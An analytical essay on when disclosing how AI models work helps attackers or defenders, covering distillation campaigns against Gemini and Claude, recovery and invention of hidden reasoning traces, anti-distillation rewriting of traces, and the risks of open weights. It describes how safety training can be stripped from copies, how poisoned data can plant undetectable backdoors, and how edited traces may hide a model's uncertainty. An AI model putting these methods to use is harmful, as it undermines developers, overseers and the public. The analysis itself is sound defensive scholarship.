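In February 2026, Google and Anthropic both reported organised attempts to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It doesn't identify the attackers or say whether they obtained any traces before then.

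Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An article on a productivity website, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, which it says was after reasoning data, and more than 13 million to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools. If that breakdown is right, much of the traffic targeted skills visible in a model's ordinary output, which hiding reasoning traces would have done less to protect.

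Both companies have a commercial interest in secrecy because they sell access to their models, and cheap copies would compete with them. Their figures come from their own records, and a count of prompts doesn't show how much any rival model improved. People also disagree about which kinds of distillation are wrong. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and says that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

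The danger to the public is less direct than the danger to the companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation attacks don't typically put average users at risk, because they don't disrupt the service or expose users' data. But it warns that someone might copy a coding model to use its abilities without its safeguards. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) cites research in which student models often lost their teachers' safety training. Protecting traces may therefore also protect the public, though neither company's report shows how often a copied model has caused harm.

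### Copying a model that hides its traces

Withholding reasoning traces doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. Panfilov and colleagues recovered such traces from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, disclosed the flaw and proposed repairs. The length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the services reported, which suggests that the text was nearly complete.

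A distiller may be able to train a student model even if a service keeps its traces secret. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary of the reasoning. This model learned from the traces of a weak open model, which anyone can read. They then used it to invent traces for a stronger teacher's answers and trained a student on the result. The invented traces don't have to match the teacher's real reasoning, as long as the student learns from them.

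The first test used R1 because its real traces were available to compare with the invented ones. The table shows the scores of two student models, Qwen and Llama, on JEEBench and on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.3% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 42.1% |
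| R1's answers | 21.6% | 61.0% | 17.2% | 44.0% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0% | 63.0% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Answers and traces invented without summaries | 29.7% | 66.4% | 16.3% | 44.8% |
| Answers and traces invented from summaries | 36.3% | 71.8% | 24.2% | 50.2% |
| R1's answers and real traces | 43.7% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 59.6% |

With summaries, the invented traces improved Qwen's performance on JEEBench about half as much as real traces did. They improved Llama's performance about half as much as real traces on MATH500 and just as much on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces doesn't prevent people from stealing a model's reasoning ability.

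That conclusion is weaker for services that also hide the summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing reasoning traces without summaries as still effective because it usually beat training on answers alone, but training on answers had made Qwen worse. Compared with student models that had no further training, those trained on these invented traces scored between 4.8 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher, a small gain at best. In these tests, much of the distiller's gain came from the summaries, which honest users also rely on to follow the reasoning.

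Zhang and colleagues also tried to copy GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that shows only answers and summaries. Collecting 10,000 responses cost about $173. They then trained Qwen on reasoning traces invented by another model. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench when the inventing model had learned from the weak open model, only 3.3 points more than with no further training. It scored 43.7% when the inventing model had learned from R1. But Qwen reached the same score by training directly on R1's traces, and Llama did better with R1's traces than with the invented ones.

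R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 87.1% on JEEBench against 85.1%, so a distiller who already had R1 gained little from the commercial model. A much stronger commercial model might be more worth copying, and the experiment with R1 and the weak open model better represents that case. The method also did not help with programming, where Llama's score fell from 13.1% to about 10% after training on traces invented for GPT-5.4 mini.

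### Rewriting traces to spoil distillation

If a service replaces its traces with summaries, honest readers lose most of the reasoning. Several groups have therefore tried to release traces that people can follow but that student models learn little from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, which uses a small language model to rewrite each trace after the teacher model has generated it.

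PART removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", in which the model seems to talk to itself. These remarks have a large effect on training because students don't expect them. The size of the correction at each token depends on how probable the student thought it was:

$$\lVert g \rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw scores for the possible tokens, $p_i$ is the probability the student gave to token $i$, and $p_y$ is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. If there are only two possible tokens and the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.02. If that probability was 0.1, the result is 1.62, which is 81 times as large.

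PART also moves conclusions ahead of the steps that support them. The multiplication would become "17 × 24 is 408, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68." A person can follow this just as easily, but a student model that learns to write in this order has to produce 408 before it has worked through any of the steps.

Student models still learned from rewritten traces, but less than from the originals. Ding and colleagues trained students of several sizes on both kinds of trace and tested them on mathematics, programming and science. The largest student, with 32 billion weights, averaged 69.8 when trained on the originals and 63.7 when trained on the rewritten traces. More data didn't make up for the rewriting. A student with 7 billion weights averaged 43.6 after training on about 114,000 rewritten traces, but 49.9 after training on 17,000 originals.

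It is harder to tell how much readers lose when a trace is rewritten. Ding and colleagues divided the original traces into pieces and found close matches for 91% of them in the rewritten versions, but for only 18% in summaries. They also collected 31 questionnaires, in which most people judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. These results favor rewritten traces over summaries, but Ding and colleagues did not ask whether people could find mistakes in the traces.

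Removing the hesitations could make mistakes harder to find. "Wait" often marks the point where a model starts to recheck or revise its reasoning, so a careful reader would look there first. A rewritten trace that opens with its conclusion in a neutral tone also resembles the expert style that Fan and colleagues found most persuasive for wrong answers. Nobody has tested whether PART makes people trust wrong answers more, but its design gives some reason to expect that it does.

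Other defences alter traces more. Antidistillation Sampling (ADS), an earlier method by Savani and colleagues, steers the teacher, as it writes, towards tokens that make the trace less useful to a stand-in student. Hartman and colleagues' Thought Anchor Removals (TARS) instead deletes whole sentences once the trace is complete. It uses the teacher's attention, a measure of how much a model draws on earlier text as it writes, to find the sentences that most influence later ones. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then sentences in which the model checks its own work. Students learned less when TARS deleted more sentences.

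Hartman and colleagues tested both methods on competition problems (MATH) and school-level word problems (GSM8K). They also had another language model rate the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness.

| Defence | Correct answers, MATH | Trace rating, MATH | Correct answers, GSM8K | Trace rating, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 4.62 | 88.9% | 4.89 |
| ADS, weakest setting tested | 53.8% | 4.44 | 38.6% | 3.04 |
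| ADS, strongest setting tested | 40.2% | 2.97 | 11.4% | 1.35 |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 4.34 | 88.9% | 4.68 |
| TARS, up to 30 sentences deleted | 54.7% | 2.56 | 88.9% | 1.06 |

TARS edits the trace only after the teacher has answered, so it can't change the teacher's accuracy. Its effect on readers has to be judged from the ratings of the traces instead. GSM8K traces with up to 30 sentences deleted were rated even lower than the worst ones from ADS. Deleting five sentences lowered the ratings much less, but TARS first deletes sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Without them, a trace may read smoothly but give a false impression of how confident the model was.

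In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found cases in which ADS preserved the right answer but filled the trace with meaningless fragments or switched between languages. They propose a small add-on to the teacher, trained to make traces less useful for distillation while keeping them close to the teacher's normal writing. Developers who adopt any of these defences should therefore test whether people can still use the traces, not just whether the answers are right.

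As Zhang and colleagues point out, a distiller can still get around all of these methods by ignoring the traces and inventing new ones from the answers. Readers would still face the methods' drawbacks. Companies may already be using defences like these. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can degrade student models, but doesn't explain how they work or whether they change what ordinary users see.

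### Personal data in traces

Traces can also expose personal data that the answer leaves out. Suppose a patient asks an assistant with access to their medical file to write to their employer about a day off for an appointment. The trace may include the fact that the appointment is at an HIV clinic, along with a decision to leave this out of the letter. The letter then mentions only a medical appointment, but anyone who reads the trace learns that it is at an HIV clinic.

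Zhang and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues both cite *Leaky Thoughts*, a 2025 study by Green and colleagues, on private information in reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues also found such information in the logs of work with AI models that software developers often post online. These logs can contain the withheld traces in encrypted form. From 315,320 blocks of reasoning in public logs, Panfilov and colleagues recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 570 blocks. The items from genuine user sessions included 33 passwords, 30 personal email addresses and 62 API keys, which give access to online services.

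In this case, hiding the reasoning made it harder for users to protect themselves. The developers couldn't read the encrypted text, so they couldn't remove private details before posting the logs. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory, not from what the user had typed. A service that returns traces, even ones users can't read, therefore needs to warn users that the traces may contain private data.

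### Showing traces to auditors

A developer can withhold traces from the public and still give them to the staff who monitor a model or to an outside auditor. An auditor investigating why a model gave dangerous advice needs the original trace, including the doubts and plans that TARS would delete, because a summary or rewritten version could hide the evidence.

The risk of distillation is also much lower with auditors, so while it may be a good reason not to publish traces, it is a weak reason to withhold them from an auditor. A distiller needs to take away thousands of traces to train on, whereas an auditor can read them on the developer's computers, under a contract that forbids copying. An auditor could break the contract, but the developer would know who had received the traces.

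Under confidential access, an auditor sees only what the developer provides, and members of the public can't check the auditor's conclusions or use a trace to question an answer they received. Confidential access can also expose personal data, since the patient in the earlier example may not want even an auditor to learn about the clinic.

### Open weights, data and training pipelines

Publishing a model's weights discloses more than showing its reasoning traces, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and generate as many traces as they like. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what happens when developers publish the weights, the training data or the pipeline. The pipeline is everything else needed to understand how the developer built the model, such as the code for filtering data and training the model.

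Developers can publish a model's weights, training data and pipeline separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 is fully closed, while Meta released the weights of Llama 4 but not its training data or pipeline. Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 and the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 are open in all three respects. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model that had closed weights but open data or an open pipeline.

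| Published part | How it can help attackers | How it can help others |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Attackers can cheaply remove a model's safety training, and can design more effective attacks | Users can run and adapt the model, and researchers can study how it works |
| Training data | Attackers can see which languages the safety training covered poorly, and anyone can search for personal information | Outsiders can check whether the developer trained the model on the questions used to test it |
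| Pipeline | Attackers who know how the developer filters data can write harmful training text that passes the filter | Outsiders can review the code for malicious or manipulative parts |

The added risk varies. Attackers often succeed against closed models too, so publishing weights may save them effort more than it gives them a new ability. Zingg and colleagues report that membership inference is only marginally stronger when the attacker has the weights, and that it is generally weak against large general-purpose models. It works better against fine-tuned models, whose training data may include confidential records. Keeping training data secret doesn't fully protect it, because researchers have extracted some by querying closed models.

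Publishing training data creates a legal risk that keeping it closed mostly avoids, because anyone can search published data for copyrighted or private material and prove that the developer used it. According to Zingg and colleagues, fear of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less training data.

### Why the comparison with open-source software fails

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software, that if enough people can read a program, someone will find each flaw and its developers can then fix it. The evidence is mixed even for software. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws. They argue that the case is weaker still for language models because of how developers train, inspect and repair them.

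Users can't check a language model against its published training data and code the way they can often check an open-source program, by rebuilding it from the published code and comparing the two copies bit by bit. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and current training methods give different weights each time, even with the same data and code. A dishonest developer could train a model on data containing a backdoor, remove the documents that planted it and publish the rest. Users would have no practical way to discover this by comparing the weights with the published data.

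Researchers are working on better ways to verify training. In attested training, a protected part of the computer's hardware records the code that ran, the data it used and the weights it produced. The hardware signs this record with a key that its manufacturer has certified, and anyone with the published files can check those files against the record. Users have to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for fine-tuning and for training small models.

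Reading the weights doesn't help much either. A programmer can usually see what a line of code does, but a particular weight has no comparable link to the model's behaviour. The training data is readable, but there is far too much of it to inspect closely, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers have shown mathematically that an attacker can build a backdoor that nobody can detect from the weights. The difficulty of interpreting a model may also hamper some attackers, because they can't easily predict what their poisoned documents will do.

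A flaw in a language model is hard to repair once someone finds it. Most software fixes change a few lines of code, and users receive them through automatic updates. A developer can fine-tune a language model to remove a dangerous behaviour, but this is unreliable and sometimes only hides the behaviour better. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but expensive, and it still can't guarantee that every output will be safe. Developers also have no standard way to send updates to people who run a model on their own computers, and an update may not work on a version those people have modified.

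Even a perfect fix might not protect the people at risk. A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers whoever runs it, so they have a reason to install the fix. If a flaw in a language model lets someone get help with building a weapon, the victims are other people, and the attacker will keep the old version. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw that version, limit how often people use it or monitor their requests, but a developer that has published the weights can do none of these things for copies that other people run.

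Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently helps attackers trying to make models produce harmful output more than it helps defenders. They base this judgement on earlier studies and did not measure how many attacks openness causes or prevents. They call for research that measures how much risk publishing each part adds. The balance could change if repairs become more reliable or if attested training becomes practical for large models.

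### The case for open models

According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models comes from experiments on models with open weights, and researchers have applied the findings to closed models as well. Restricting open weights might therefore slow down defenders as well as attackers. But attacks designed on an open model also sometimes work on an unrelated closed one.

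If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never learns it, and this protection is fairly robust even when the weights are public. But publishing the details of the data filter could weaken it by showing attackers how to get poisoned text past it. A model's original training also limits how much fine-tuning can raise its abilities, so a developer can try to find the most dangerous version others could make before deciding whether to release the model.

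Openness also gives users more control. They can adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect, or add their own safety measures. The developer can't switch off their copy or quietly replace it with a weaker model. In 2026, US export controls temporarily suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A similar order couldn't have disabled copies of an open model that people were already running. But users who can't train models still depend on developers for newer ones, and running a large model requires expensive hardware.

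A developer can allow outside scrutiny without publishing everything. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give a government auditor confidential access to its weights, data and pipeline, and agree to unannounced checks that it is still serving the audited model. This avoids releasing the weights to attackers, but fewer people can review the model. Even after reading all the data and code, the auditor may be unable to prove that this data and code produced the weights. Official approval could also lead the public to trust the model more than the audit justifies.

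## When disclosure makes a system less safe on balance

The argument over whether to disclose how a security system works is much older than machine learning. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. According to the rule now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key needs to stay secret. The key is a short piece of information, such as a string of random digits, that determines exactly how the cipher scrambles a message.

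Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy already knows how their cipher works, though it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the design. Many people have to know the design, and one of them may take a bribe or lose a machine to the enemy. An army can then issue new keys quickly, but it would need far longer to design and distribute a new cipher.

### What could serve as a model's key

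A cryptographic key is useful because it is random, easy to replace and hard to work out from the messages it protects. It is difficult to find any part of a learned model that has all three properties.

The weights seem the closest match to a key, because they distinguish one model from another of the same design. But a model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer reveals something about them, and a few exact scores can reveal the lender's entire formula. Replacing the weights also achieves less than replacing a key, because an attack designed for one model sometimes works on another and may well still work after retraining.

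A detector's alarm threshold is easy to replace, but an intruder may find it quickly because it is only one number. Suppose it has a thousand possible settings, and the intruder can control how unusual their traffic looks and tell which attempts set off an alarm. They can find the setting in ten attempts by repeatedly halving the range. Personal data in the training set can't be replaced after a leak, because retraining a hospital's model, for example, doesn't change the medical histories that were exposed.

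Developers can't apply Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing everything about a model except one small secret. They can still test the model against attackers who have seen its explanations. If the attacks fail, releasing the explanations probably does little harm. If they succeed, the system's safety depends on keeping the explanations secret, which may be hard.

### Helping attackers and helping defenders

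Armies hide the positions of their mines, while most civilian cryptographers publish their ciphers. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain when each approach makes sense. He classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, for example by showing defenders how to fix a flaw.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
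|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the information is already widely available | Open source: publish it |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: both effects are large, so defenders may share it only among themselves |

Whether disclosure makes a system less safe depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees this will walk around it and can warn others. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it, or can't pass on what they learn. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and post any weakness online, so hiding its design gives little protection.

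The lender's website resembles the firewall, because anyone can apply and see the result. The substation's detector is different, because an intruder learns little about it from an alarm that only the analyst sees. Swire makes an exception for intrusion detection and other surveillance for a similar reason: an attacker can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it is there. Showing the intruder which features set off the alarm would remove the defender's advantage.

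Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about Swire's model, warned that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that this was often hard to estimate. Developers of a learned model can at least measure marginal leakage, the extra success an attack has when the attacker sees the explanation, but only for the attacks they think to test.

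### A simple balance

Swire's categories don't settle what to do when disclosure helps both sides, because they rank its effects only as high or low. A short calculation shows what the answer depends on. If $a$ is the share of attacks that get past the model, and $d$ is the share of those that operators catch, then the share of all attacks that succeed is

$$\text{loss} = a(1-d)$$

The figures in this table are hypothetical.

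| Who sees explanations | Attacks that pass the model ($a$) | Share of those that operators catch ($d$) | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone | 16% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Operators only | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The explanations make operators twice as likely to catch an attack that passes the model. Releasing them to everyone still leaves the system less safe than releasing none, because more attacks now get past the model. The break-even value of $a$ is the one that brings the loss back to 8%:

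$$a(1-0.4) = 0.08 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a = \frac{0.08}{0.6} \approx 13.3\%$$

Releasing the explanations to everyone therefore makes this system safer only if fewer than 13.3% of attacks pass the model, a third more than the share that passes without explanations. If the share stays at 16%, disclosure makes the system safer only if operators catch more than half of the attacks that pass the model.

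The calculation assumes the number of attacks doesn't change. If easier attacks attract more attackers, and the number of attacks rises from 100 to 125 a year, the number that succeed rises from 8 to 12. The calculation also assumes attackers don't use the explanations to deceive the operators. An intruder who knows which alarms analysts tend to dismiss might lower $d$ as well as raise $a$.

The formula also leaves out ordinary errors, which may be far more common than attacks. Explanations could help operators correct these errors, but operators get that benefit even if nobody else sees the explanations. The case for wider release therefore depends on what other people would do with them. For example, applicants could challenge a refusal, or researchers could report a flaw.

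Few developers will know $a$ and $d$ precisely, but they can ask what would change them:

- whether the explanation contains what an attack needs
- whether attackers could get that information anyway
- whether defenders can act on what they learn
- whether anyone can repair the flaws that come to light
- who receives the explanation

### What attackers gain

An explanation raises $a$ only if it contains information that helps with the attack. A gradient reveals the weights of a logistic model, whereas the occlusion maps that Ben Hmida and colleagues tested identified very few training records. Developers have to check this separately for each kind of attack. An occlusion map shows which parts of an image matter to the model, so it could help someone plan an evasion even if it reveals almost nothing about the training data.

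Disclosing useful information also doesn't help attackers who already have it. Proofpoint's email filter gave no explanations, but its scores were enough for researchers to copy it. Still, some attackers may lack information that others could easily obtain. Swire interviewed network security experts, who suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow instructions that someone else wrote and can't continue if one step fails. An explanation with nothing new for an expert might get these attackers past that step.

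Publication can also save attackers time. According to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, attackers used public demonstration code for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organisations within hours in December 2025. Explanations would probably help attackers more slowly, because an attacker can run demonstration code almost immediately but has to build an attack around a feature attribution.

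### People who adapt to a known rule

When a model makes decisions about people, disclosing how it works can help them game it. Strategic classification is the study of people who change their features to get a better decision when that decision is worth the effort or expense of the change.

Suppose the lender's applicants repay if their true score is zero or more, and default otherwise. Anyone can raise the score the lender sees by up to 10 points with cosmetic changes, such as temporarily moving a debt to a relative, that don't make them more likely to repay. The lender's mistakes then depend on both the threshold and what applicants think it is.

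| Actual threshold | What applicants believe | The lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They have no idea, so they change nothing | None |
| 0 | The threshold is 0 | Approves people with true scores from −10 to 0 |
| 10 | The threshold is 10 | None |
| 10 | The threshold is 8 | Refuses people with true scores from 0 to 10 |
| 10 | The threshold is 12 | Refuses people with true scores from 0 to 2 |

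Publishing the threshold of 0 encourages applicants to game it. The lender can then raise the threshold to 10, which all applicants who would repay can reach and no others can. This rule satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because it works even when everyone knows it, but it burdens good applicants, who have to make cosmetic changes to get a loan.

Hiding the new threshold can do more harm than publishing it. If the threshold is 10 but applicants believe it is 8, those with lower scores do just enough to reach 8, and those between 8 and 10 do nothing. The lender then refuses all the good applicants with true scores below 10, so a two-point error in applicants' belief causes mistakes across a ten-point range.

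Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the cost of this secrecy the price of opacity:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

Here $\text{err}(f, \hat{f})$ is the share of wrong decisions when the lender uses rule $f$ and applicants respond to their guess, $\hat{f}$, and $\text{err}(f, f)$ is the share when applicants know the rule. If $\text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$ is positive, secrecy makes the decisions less accurate.

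Researchers used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, to estimate how much accuracy a lender loses by keeping its rule secret. The simulated lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming by people who knew it, and each simulated applicant had to guess the rule from decisions about other people. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, the lender refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved under a public rule.

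Secrecy was worse for people with few useful contacts. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to model what each applicant could learn from others. One woman would have received a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she guessed the rule badly, changed her application and was refused. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which decisions became unfair because some groups could learn only from people similar to themselves.

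The results from Prosper don't show that secret rules are always less accurate. The simulated lender hid a rule designed for people who knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict applicants' guesses could take them into account, and they also found cases where secrecy helped. In the made-up example, suppose the threshold is 0 but applicants believe it is 5. Only those with true scores of at least −5 try to game it, so the lender wrongly approves people across a range of 5 points instead of 10. The simulation also measured accuracy against Prosper's own risk scores, not actual repayment.

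People may instead know the rules from previous years, as students do when universities publish past cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply a decision-maker's mistakes by roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ measures how much weight people give to older rules. This factor is ten when $\gamma = 0.9$. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different profiles that people can make look identical. These are worst-case results for settings where a perfect rule exists, so hiding a rule may add far fewer mistakes in practice.

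A decision-maker can also disclose part of a rule. The lender might announce two rules, one strict about income and the other strict about debt, and promise to use one of them without saying which. Cautious applicants who could satisfy only one rule would then have no reason to try. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) shows that partial disclosure like this generally produces the most accurate decisions. The paper assumes that people act only if they are sure of success, and it tests the idea on simulated behaviour. Applicants willing to gamble would still try to satisfy one of the rules.

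Partial disclosure can mislead honest applicants, but *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that counterfactual explanations avoid this by design. An applicant who learns that a debt of 20 would be low enough doesn't have to guess the rule. The same advice helps anyone copying the model, so an explanation that is good for applicants can be risky for the lender.

The argument against secrecy is strongest when honest people need to adapt to the rule. A creditworthy loan applicant may need to know the lender's threshold, but a device at a substation can send normal messages without any information about the detector. Hiding how the detector works therefore harms honest parties much less than hiding the threshold does.

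### What defenders can do with explanations

Viganò and Magazzeni point out that defenders need to understand a vulnerability to fix it, just as attackers need to understand it to exploit it. They say that better explanations could have prevented some past attacks, but they don't test this.

Some explanations do point to the right problem. The substation display ranks different features first for falsified messages and for flooding attacks, which could help an analyst identify the type of attack. A saliency map can expose a simple backdoor.

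People still have to recognise what the explanation shows. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heat maps contained clues to the models' bias, but there was no good evidence that they protected clinicians from it. If explanations don't help operators either, $d$ stays at 20% in the hypothetical example, and any increase in $a$ makes the system less safe.

Explanations may also fail to show auditors that a model is unfair. Datta and colleagues cite research that found them unreliable for this, and other research in which they worked better for some groups than others. Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that explanations of neural networks often reflect the model's behaviour more accurately for some groups. If they are least accurate for the group that the model treats worst, an auditor could miss that unfairness.

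The number of papers about harmful trade-offs is also a poor measure of the overall balance. Cresswell deliberately collects conflicts between goals such as privacy and explainability, but acknowledges that these goals can support each other. To measure the balance directly, researchers would have to estimate $a$ and $d$ for the same system, with explanations available to both attackers and operators. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had no attacker, and marginal leakage doesn't include the operator's response.

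Defenders also can't respond to attacks they don't notice. Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on a security mailing list, objected that people would know if someone had stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked their computer. Attacks that copy a model or infer private data are especially easy to miss, because they leave the original untouched and the attacker can do much of the work offline. For these attacks, $d$ may be close to zero with or without explanations, so operators' improved judgement can't make up for the information that attackers gain.

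Even defenders who notice an attack may not have time to investigate. An article on a London School of Economics blog argues that disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overburdened. For example, an analyst facing hundreds of false alarms may not read the explanation of a real one.

### Flaws that defenders can repair

Disclosure may make a system less safe at first but safer later, if it leads someone to repair a flaw. Suppose that without disclosure, nobody finds the flaw and 8% of attacks succeed all year. If everyone receives explanations, 9.6% succeed until the flaw is repaired and 4% afterward. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, disclosure makes the system safer over the year only if the repair takes less than about eight and a half months. The average success rate for the year would be 5.4% with a three-month repair and about 9.1% with an 11-month repair.

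Some flaws can't be repaired. Swire argues that if defenders have fixed everything they can, disclosing a remaining flaw only tells more attackers how to exploit it. A developer can change a detector's threshold in minutes, but can't fix copies of a language model that other people run, or make a patient's leaked record private again.

The time available for repairs may also be shrinking. In a discussion of AI systems that find software flaws, security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, suggests that finding and exploiting flaws is currently easier than finding and fixing them. It predicts that defenders will gain the advantage as AI gets better at writing secure code, but this may not apply to flaws in learned models, which are usually harder to repair.

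### Who receives the explanation

In the hypothetical example, the safest choice was to show explanations only to operators. This requires the organisation to know who its defenders are and to reach them without informing attackers. Swire concludes that secrecy suits armies because they can identify their own members and order them to improve a defence. Disclosure works better when many independent people need the information and it can't be shared with only the friendly ones. A software company, for example, can't explain a flaw to millions of customers without hackers finding out.

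The substation is closer to the army, because only a few analysts need to see why an alarm went off. The lender is closer to the software company. It can't separate honest applicants from those who want to game the rule, because both apply through the same website. It could give each applicant only their own explanation, but applicants can share what they receive. Ghalme and colleagues describe a campaign in Germany that asked the public to donate their data so it could reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score.

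An organisation may also restrict explanations for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A lender that hides its model from applicants may be preventing fraud, protecting a trade secret, or both. If it cites security, an auditor can ask which attack the explanations would make easier, and by how much. If the lender can't answer, it may be denying applicants the chance to challenge mistakes mainly to protect its business.

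## Limiting what explanations disclose

A lender can't reserve its explanations for staff, because refused applicants need them too. But it can change what the explanations contain, how the model learns from personal data, or who can open a stored report. Each measure protects only some things, and Oksuz and colleagues found none that covered all five acquisition paths.

| Defence | What it mainly protects | Where it works | What stays exposed |
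|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Training records | Any explanation computed only from the model | The person being explained, and the model |
| Differentially private explanations | Records the explanation method uses | Explanations the service returns | Usually the person being explained |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Mostly membership of the training data | Explanations the service returns | Explanations that attackers derive themselves |
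| Query limits | The model | Repeated requests to the service | Stolen reports, and models that take few queries to copy |
| Access control, encryption and deletion | The person being explained | Stored and shared reports | Whatever attackers learn from their own queries |

An adaptive attacker knows about a defence and changes the attack to get around it, for example by averaging several noisy explanations or explaining a stand-in model instead. Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers often test altered explanations only against a fixed attacker, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

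### Differentially private training

Training is differentially private if including or leaving out any one record hardly changes the probability of any result:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one record, $M(D)$ is the model trained on $D$, and $S$ is any set of possible models. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget gives a stronger guarantee. $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the model's weights in a training step and then adds random noise to the step.

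The inequality also limits membership inference. An attacker's true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members under a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$. With a budget of 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit is above 100% and has no effect.

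An explanation computed only from a differentially private model can't weaken the model's privacy guarantee, because the guarantee already covers an attacker who has the entire model and could compute the explanation themselves. An attacker who otherwise sees only labels may still learn more about the training data from explanations, but the guaranteed limit on privacy loss stays the same.

Private training doesn't protect private records that the explanation method itself uses, such as the other applicants' files that SHAP uses for comparison. It also leaves new patients exposed, as in the hospital example, and doesn't prevent someone from copying the model. The noise added during training changes the model's weights, but those weights are fixed once training ends, and one gradient from a logistic model still reveals them.

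Private training can considerably reduce a model's performance. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that, with privacy budgets between 8 and 10, their models' performance fell by 10% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on the traffic signs. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found practical settings of DP-SGD reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both classification and explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues noted that private training may also move the decision boundary and make recourse harder to act on.

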